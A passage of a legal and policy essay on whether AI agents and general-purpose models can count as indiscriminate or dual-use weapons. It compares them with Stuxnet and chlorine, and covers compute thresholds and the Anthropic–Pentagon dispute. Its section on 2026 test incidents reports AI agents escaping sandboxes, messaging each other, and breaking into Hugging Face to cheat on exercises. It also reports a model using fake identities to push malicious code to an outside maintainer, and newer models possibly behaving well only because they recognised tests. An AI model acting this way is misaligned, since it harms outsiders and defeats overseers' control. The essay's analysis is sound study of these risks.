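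Rule 105 of the manual forbids means or methods of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature, which it defines by the same tests of aim and effects as Article 51(4). Austria took a similar position in 2024, quoted on the same NATO centre's page *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, that states may not use cyber means that "are indiscriminate in nature".

The commentary on the rule gives two examples. In the first, an attacker can place malware on specific military computers, but the malware will inevitably spread into civilian networks and do harm that the attacker cannot control. Using it breaks the rule. In the second, malware resembling Stuxnet spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only particular enemy equipment. Using it does not break the rule, because the experts count uncontrolled harm but disregard uncontrolled copying that merely annoys people. However, according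 to The Washington Times (2013), the experts behind the manual's first edition agreed unanimously that the real Stuxnet was an act of force, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence.

The answer then depends on what counts as harm, and the experts disagreed about that. Most held that data is intangible and therefore not an "object" in the legal sense, so deleting civilian records is not in itself an attack on a civilian object. A minority wanted to protect data that civilians depend on, such as bank and tax records. The experts also disagreed about when a computer that stops working counts as damaged. Most said it does if the repair requires new physical parts, and some also included cases where the owner has to reinstall the operating system. *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, an earlier legal study, treats an object as a physical thing, like most of the experts. Governments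 disagree too. Israel counts only tangible things as objects, while France says the principle of distinction protects civilian data such as bank and medical files.

Maersk's chairman said the company had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers after NotPetya. This is damage on the broader view but mostly not on the narrower one. If the narrower view is right, a worm could erase the records of half a continent and still fall outside Rule 105, as long as nothing physical broke as a result. That is a good reason to doubt the narrower view, though it does not show that states have abandoned it.

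### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. The remaining run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

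In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the permitted route and then submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the exercise. It used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but people spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

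The institute had given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid using it against outsiders or deceiving people. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. Some prompts also mistakenly prohibited the only workable route to the answer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such a prompt.

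The institute's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their past work into a summary and continue from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the malicious submission, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and had Mythos 5 resume. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

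With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 still went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers asked it separately about the attack, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After they added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

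Replaying one incident shows little about how common the conduct is, so the researchers also built 100 other simulated exercises and ran eight models through each one several times. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
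| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. OpenAI's did progressively worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra is hard to judge, though, because in 89 per cent of its runs its written reasoning included a correct statement that the tool results were fabricated.

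The low scores also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its score of zero may reflect a lack of skill more than restraint. The newer Claude models often noted that they might be in a test of their behaviour, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

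### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents, unlike those at the institute, had no permission to use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran them on isolated virtual computers. Most of the agents involved used a research model that the company never meant to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

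The agents got out through flaws in a shared internal service, which they also used to leave one another messages. They then looked on other people's systems for solutions to their exercises. Over several days in July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also got into a customer's application at another cloud company and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

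The agents went to Hugging Face, which no instruction had mentioned, to cheat on tasks they could not solve honestly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 account for 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. By the time of the break-in, many agents already had the answer but kept attacking because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it, and the break-in gained them nothing.

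Some of the agents read the messages, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on these exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the surrounding software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

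Neither this incident nor the institute's was an attack under Article 51(4), because there was no armed conflict. Even in wartime, Rule 105 might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents mostly copied data rather than destroying it. Even lawyers who would protect civilian data from deletion see copying as closer to spying than to damage.

### Whether anyone can direct an agent that picks its own targets

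Unlike a gunner, who chooses where to fire, the user of an AI agent gives it a goal, and the agent picks the machines and people it deals with along the way. If it may pick a stranger's software project, one can argue that nobody can direct it at a specific objective, and that it would therefore fail the test on aim as a weapon. The best evidence for this is the replays, in which sixteen corrections about who the maintainer was changed Mythos 5's answers but had no visible effect on its actions.

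Stuxnet also picked its targets after release, so that cannot be the whole objection. Its programmers described the machines it should attack rather than listing them, and the worm applied that description the same way every time. An agent also works from a description, written in ordinary language, but applies it unreliably. The objection therefore depends on how unreliable the agent is. In the replays, a plain prohibition cut the attacks from 25 out of 25 to 3 out of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, and a real operator would probably put the prohibition in the main instructions, where it might work better. Mythos 5 could be directed in that set-up, but only unreliably, and no army should accept a weapon that strikes an expressly forbidden target in about one case out of eight.

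This finding is about Mythos 5 and doesn't extend to general-purpose models as a class. If generality itself made a model impossible to direct, the eight models in the table should have strayed at roughly similar rates. Their rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation even after allowing generously for models that recognised the test. Mythos 5 itself stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs in the original exercise.

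Both organisations had also removed safeguards that customers normally get. The institute had switched off the filters that block hacking, and it says that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. This is more reassuring for an ordinary customer than for an army, because a filter that blocks cyberattacks would also block the attack that the army had ordered. The army would have to switch the filter off, which would recreate something close to the test conditions, as would a criminal's use of a downloadable model. Standing instructions and limits on tools are more relevant in these cases, since they can narrow what an agent attacks without stopping it from attacking. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging for that reason, although it is evidence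 of better targeting only if the agents kept working on their assigned exercises.

Some of the misdirected attacks were caused by the set-up rather than the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. In one case, detailed in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the exercise's target was a fictional company with the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the website. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic considered its July incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training.

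That explanation fits the case of Opus 4.7 and the website better than that of Mythos 5 and the maintainer. UK AISI acknowledges that its prompts were faulty but adds that some agents strayed even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. In the replays, the researchers had in effect given Mythos 5 accurate information about its environment. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue, though they admit that their evidence is indirect. If they are right, the fault is in the model's weights and would persist in other set-ups.

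Agents do better than worms on the test of effects, because an agent needs a running model and whoever runs the model can stop it. The institute ended every run within an hour of its first alert, which NotPetya's creators could not have done. But the operator has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. In late August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system at that time would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in, but it had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident. Agents can also leave things behind. In the institute's exercise, one agent posted instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

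An operator's prior knowledge matters here, much as it did for Milan Martić. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. The company rebuilt the service the agents had exploited and resumed the exercises in July. OpenAI says that the people handling the July outage did not understand what the earlier signs meant. An operator could still offer that excuse in July 2026, but it became much weaker in August, once both organisations had published what their agents had done.

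## Chlorine and the definition of a weapon by its purpose

People write malware such as NotPetya to do damage. Chlorine is a closer match for a general-purpose AI model, because nearly everyone who buys it has a harmless use in mind. Waterworks kill bacteria with it and factories make plastics from it. But chlorine is dual-use, meaning that it also has harmful uses, and armies gassed each other with it in the First World War. The diplomats who banned chemical weapons needed a definition that covered chlorine in a bomb but not in a reservoir, so they chose one that depends on the chemical's intended purpose.

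### How the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article II(1)(a) classes every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the "types and quantities" of the chemical fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

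A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine obviously qualifies. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an explainer on a blog about chemical and biological arms, stresses that prohibition is the treaty's default, so chlorine counts as a weapon unless its owner's purpose takes it out of the category. Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

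- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

An army may therefore chlorinate its soldiers' drinking water.

Anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, but the wording on types and quantities gives inspectors a way to check that claim. For example, a few litres of sarin would be the wrong type of chemical for a pesticide company, and enough chlorine for a large city would be the wrong quantity for a village waterworks.

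The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and Schedule 3 holds ones that industry makes in bulk. Chlorine is on none of the lists because, according to The Trench, the negotiators did not expect anyone to fight with it again, and the world makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much to inspect. Its absence doesn't make it a lawful weapon, because OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Trench adds that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in arguments about chlorine.

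According to OPCW (2026), a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016. The cylinder hit a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital, burst, and released chlorine that spread through the valley. The gas injured 35 people the investigators could name and affected dozens more. The investigators used a standard of "reasonable grounds" to believe, and they are not a court. An earlier mission had concluded in OPCW (2022) that the weapon was an industrial chlorine cylinder.

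The industrial cylinder was not itself a chemical weapon, because Article II(1)(b) covers munitions only if they were "specifically designed" to do harm with toxic chemicals. In a correction to the 2026 report, OPCW (2026) noted that such cylinders "are intended for multiple uses" and that the markings it had described did not indicate where this one came from or what it held. The chlorine was still a chemical weapon, because a chemical can count as one separately from the munition that carries it.

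Chlorine is hard to aim, and its effects are hard to contain. A helicopter crew can choose roughly where a cylinder lands, but the gas then drifts with the wind and sinks into low ground. The Convention's ban does not depend on this, because chlorine that killed only soldiers in a trench would be just as illegal. The Convention allows chlorine only when somebody holds it for its normal, lawful uses.

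States had earlier taken the same approach to disease in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Article I, reproduced in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording relies more on justification than on intention. A laboratory director's good intentions are no defence if the freezer holds more anthrax than any vaccine project could need. Quantity is weaker evidence for germs than for gas, though, because a small sample can grow into a stockpile within days. The biological treaty also has no inspectorate like the OPCW.

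### Compute thresholds and export controls for AI models

The United States first tried to sort AI models by technical thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, dealt with "dual-use foundation models". These had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

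The definition therefore referred partly to what a model could do. But Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the order's regulatory trigger was an input, the amount of computation used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The definition also depended on a model's size, and NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what fell outside it.

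In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended this approach to exports with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Gupta and Reddie note that training compute again mainly determined which models needed a licence. Open-weight models did not need one because, as Tech Policy Press observes, nobody can practically contain them after publication.

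Neither measure lasted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the export rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The department also told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Sources differ on whether the rule was formally rescinded. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Pillsbury, another law firm, describes only a plan to rescind it. In July 2026 Tech Policy Press still referred to the control on model weights as existing but unenforced.

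The current order on advanced models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, relies on tests of ability instead of computing power. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

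Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The letter relied on a rule about purpose, specifically military-intelligence end uses, but the essay in Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. The essay also casts doubt on whether a company exports a model by answering a foreigner's questions, since the user never receives the weights. Commerce soon let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after finding its safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By mid-July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary.

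Controls on chips have outlasted those on models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises a rule in force since 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

A threshold can help officials decide where to look, as the chemical schedules do. But the schedules operate alongside a general definition, so a chemist who invents an unlisted nerve agent has still made a chemical weapon. The compute thresholds had no such definition, so a developer who trained a dangerous model with slightly less than 10^26 operations fell outside the reporting rule.

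### The dual-use argument

People who hold that a general-purpose model is no weapon can argue from its lawful uses in three steps:

1. A thing with large lawful uses is not a weapon.
2. A general-purpose model has large lawful uses.
3. So a general-purpose model is not a weapon.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is hard to deny that models have large lawful uses. But the cylinder at Kafr Zeita is a counterexample to the opening premise as stated, because few chemicals have larger lawful uses than chlorine, and the chlorine in that cylinder was a weapon. The premise is true only of kinds of things, not of every individual item, as in the earlier example of the tractor packed with explosives. American courts apply a related idea to copying devices when they ask about "substantial noninfringing uses". If the premise is limited to kinds of things, the argument shows that models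 in general are not weapons, but it shows nothing about a particular copy in a particular configured system. It also doesn't show that models need no controls, since even peaceful users of chlorine must follow storage rules.

One objection is that a civilian model can be turned into a military one so cheaply that the label "civilian" means little. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, treats this as a problem for states trying to read one another's intentions. A model trained for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and a customer-support model could help analyse intelligence. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on specialised examples, costs far less than building a model from scratch.

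Chlorine, however, is at least as easy to convert, since the Syrian air force needed little more than a cylinder and a helicopter. Being easy to convert doesn't make something a weapon, but it means a finding that it is civilian can go out of date quickly and with little warning to other states.

Hickey also thought that converting civilian models to military use was harder in practice than in theory. In July 2024 Hickey judged that a given percentage improvement in civilian models led to a much smaller percentage improvement in military capabilities, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armies had to test them and retrain their staff. Armies have since built language models into command platforms, as Human Rights Watch described in its 2026 briefing, so civilian progress probably now improves military capabilities more than it did then.

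Another objection is that nobody can remove a model's military abilities and keep its civilian ones. Hickey gives the example of long-term planning, which is useful to a general and to a business. The same is true of chlorine, because the reactivity that kills bacteria also burns lungs. But a tonne of chlorine in a water main cannot also be in a bomb, so each tonne has one purpose at a time. A hosted model can help a nurse and a hacker in the same second. Its purpose therefore has to be judged one use at a time, and a model has far more uses than there are tanks of chlorine.

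The objection about quantity is stronger. Inspectors can infer a purpose from the size of a chemical stockpile, but not from the number of copies of a model, because a school and an army each need only one. Further copies cost almost nothing, so a treaty limit on their number would be pointless. Hickey also points out that the weights fit in relatively small files, which makes theft hard to detect.

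The word "types" is still of some use here, as it is for germs. Hickey notes that fine-tuning data reveals more about an actor's aims than the huge, general data used at the start of training. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, made to train a system that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A civilian business such as a delivery company would have no use for that data. The computing power an operator uses to run a model is also still an informative quantity, because running a million copies at once takes a great many chips.

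### Telling civilian models from military ones

Hickey's answer to the uncertainty is to ask where in a model's development an outsider could tell the two purposes apart.

| Stage | What an outsider would examine | How easily civilian and military purposes can be told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data, algorithms, computing power | Poorly, though computing power is the most promising |
| Capabilities | What the trained model can do | Less easily as models become more general |
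| System | Software and hardware around the model | Moderately for software, well for hardware |
| Deployment | Who uses the model and how | More easily if civilian and military versions are specialised |

These are Hickey's judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. The evidence improves as one moves from the model alone to the machine it controls. Hickey illustrates this with Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported putting it in the Black Sea because it could do little against Russian missiles. A more general system would have reassured him less.

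Hickey therefore thinks limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch their owners destroy them. Hickey also proposes that states test one another's models, as they once flew over one another's territory under the Open Skies Treaty. But a government could pass the test with one model and put another in its missiles, and Hickey admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses.

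### Gupta and Reddie's case against compute thresholds

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to judge AI by intended use and foreseeable effect instead of by hardware. The "mirage" of their title is the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it. Their best evidence is that Ukraine's army uses modest chips to run models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models have. They also point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls.

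This evidence shows that a compute threshold misses dangerous systems, but it is weaker evidence about general-purpose models. A purpose test easily catches a small model that guides a drone to a tank, because its purpose is obvious. Large general-purpose models are harder, and for them Gupta and Reddie's own definition stops being a purpose test. They count a system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. Their examples include designing new pathogens and generating attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

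Under that second condition, a model that finds software flaws is a weapon even when a hospital is using it to repair its own systems. If the Chemical Weapons Convention worked this way, every waterworks that stores chlorine would hold a chemical weapon. Gupta and Reddie include the condition for a fair reason, which is that intent is hard to prove and discovering it after the harm is done is too late to prevent it. They also try to narrow the condition by excluding systems that would need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that might be adapted to spot military targets. But this exclusion helps specialised models more than general ones, which need little or no retraining to change tasks.

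Gupta and Reddie's practical proposal is easier to accept. They want an independent public body to continually test whether models can perform tasks such as proposing a workable route to a toxic molecule, because a model can answer questions about chemical precursors without being able to do that. Regulators would then adjust compute thresholds to match the results. Like the chemical schedules, the thresholds would direct officials' attention without defining the weapon. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers could train their models to do well on the tests, and that whoever runs the tests would gain considerable power.

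### Whose purpose counts

A company that sells one model to hospitals, schools, banks and armies has no single purpose for it, just as a chlorine manufacturer has no single purpose for its chlorine. The Convention still works for chlorine because, under it, a chemical's purpose can change as the chemical changes hands. The chlorine at Kafr Zeita became a weapon when people acquired or prepared it for an attack, whatever its manufacturer had intended. A purpose test applied to AI in the same way would depend on who is running a configured system and what they are using it for. Hickey similarly argues that systems are civilian or military depending on who uses them.

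A test based on purpose nearly always clears the developer, because "other peaceful purposes" is a very wide exemption that a company selling to the public can honestly claim. The main exception is a developer who knows what a particular customer is planning, since the Convention also forbids helping anyone carry out a prohibited activity.

The biological treaty suggests a stricter test for developers. A regulator could ask whether each type of ability in a product is justified for the people who will get it, rather than what the developer intends. The public has no obvious need for a chatbot that can design pathogens, and Hickey suggests reserving versions with more dual-use potential for vetted researchers. This approach works only where developers can separate the dangerous ability from the model's other abilities. It would fail for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and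 repairing software flaws is usually good at exploiting them.

Proving a user's purpose is slow even when there is physical evidence. The OPCW named the Syrian air force as responsible for the attack on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after it happened. Its investigators had a corroded cylinder, 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, but they got full access to the country only after its government had fallen. The developer of a hosted model can see from its logs what a user was trying to do, which is better evidence of purpose than a cylinder, but has no such evidence when someone runs a downloaded copy.

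A purpose test also does not cover harm that nobody intended. The UK AI Security Institute did not intend Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software project, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. The Convention's drafters never had to deal with this problem, because chlorine drifts but does not pick new targets. The tests on aim and effects are therefore still needed for AI agents, even when the operator's purpose is peaceful.

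## Claude in weapons and the dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's Claude models. Officials wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow them in weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, because it thought the models were too unreliable. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully, but neither ruled on whether anyone could aim a weapon run by Claude. The ICRC had addressed that subject four months before the dispute, arguing that an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot predict what it will do.

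### What the Pentagon wanted and what Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security work with looser terms than the public product. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

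In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to every contract under which the department buys AI.

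Anthropic had different reasons for the two exclusions. It thought that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and in a public statement on 26 February it called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. The reliability objection therefore applied to the models of early 2026 and might not apply to better ones.

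Hegseth replied that a supplier may not set limits on the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

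The Pentagon's strongest argument is about how exceptions would be granted. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to an exclusion. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. An exclusion fixed in advance is much less of a veto, because the military knows before the battle what it cannot do with the product and can buy a different one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

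The phrase "all lawful uses" does not permit a Claude-run weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective, because using one breaks customary law. The clause mostly determines who judges whether a particular weapon can be so directed. The Pentagon's wording would leave that to its own lawyers and testers, while Anthropic's reflected a judgement the company had already made for every weapon of this kind. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a weapons reviewer needs to know. But the Pentagon knows far more about the sensors, the targets and the places where it expects to fight.

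### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke a supply-chain law that Congress first passed in 2010.

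That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had written that Anthropic met the definition because its terms would give it an "operational veto". Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not a covert act. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the exclusions, and it may end its contracts with Anthropic and choose another supplier.

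She also found that once Anthropic delivers the model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The exclusions in the Pentagon's terms were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later, the government's concern was instead that the company might poison a future version of the model.

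The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, applying a separate law passed in 2018. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority left it to the president and the secretary to weigh such risks.

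The two courts applied different laws and also viewed the evidence differently. Lin attributed Claude's refusal of requests from a public health agency to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeal judges treated built-in refusals as a reason for concern about military systems.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still under way in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to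 agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, or whether a weapon that relied on it would be lawful. The appeal judges and Anthropic were both worried about controllability. Anthropic feared that a model might attack the wrong people, while the judges feared that it might refuse a lawful order, which could lose a battle but would not make a weapon indiscriminate.

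The government also relied on the opacity of AI models. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called them "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument is awkward for a department that wants to use such models for everything the law allows, because if testing cannot show whether a supplier has tampered with a model, it may also fail to show whether the model can tell a tank from a bus. The Pentagon would need good tests for both problems, though they differ somewhat because a saboteur designs a fault to escape testing and ordinary errors are not designed.

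### The ICRC's argument from opacity

The ICRC makes its case in general terms, without naming Claude or any other model. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.
2. Directing and limiting are jobs for people, because the law of war places its duties on commanders and soldiers rather than on machines.
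3. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose each target, or the time and place of each strike. The only way to direct the weapon is to judge in advance all the strikes it might make.
4. Nobody can make that judgement about a weapon whose output they cannot understand, predict or explain.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore "tantamount to blind firing", and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

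The third step is demanding because the ICRC wants the commander, when activating the weapon, to consider the whole area and period in which it will be active, along with any reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander should have anticipated, for example, that a school bus might turn into the road an hour later.

The ICRC is most concerned about two kinds of weapon. The first keeps learning after the attack has begun, so it may strike in circumstances its user did not foresee. The second is a complex swarm, whose members can behave together in ways that none would alone. A commander could know the swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

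The argument's main difficulty is in its fourth step, because understanding, predicting and explaining are different things. A gunner can direct a shell without understanding ballistics if the firing table is good. To aim a weapon, a person needs to predict what it will hit. Understanding and explanation help indirectly, by giving some reason to think a prediction will hold where nobody has tested the weapon. So a user who can predict a weapon's behaviour well but cannot explain it is not necessarily firing blind.

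A weapon can also be easy to understand and still be indiscriminate. The ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons, and people understand why they explode. Landmines are dangerous to civilians because the person who lays one cannot know who will step on it. Explaining how a weapon works is therefore neither enough to make it discriminate nor strictly necessary.

### Error rates, degrees of opacity and tight limits

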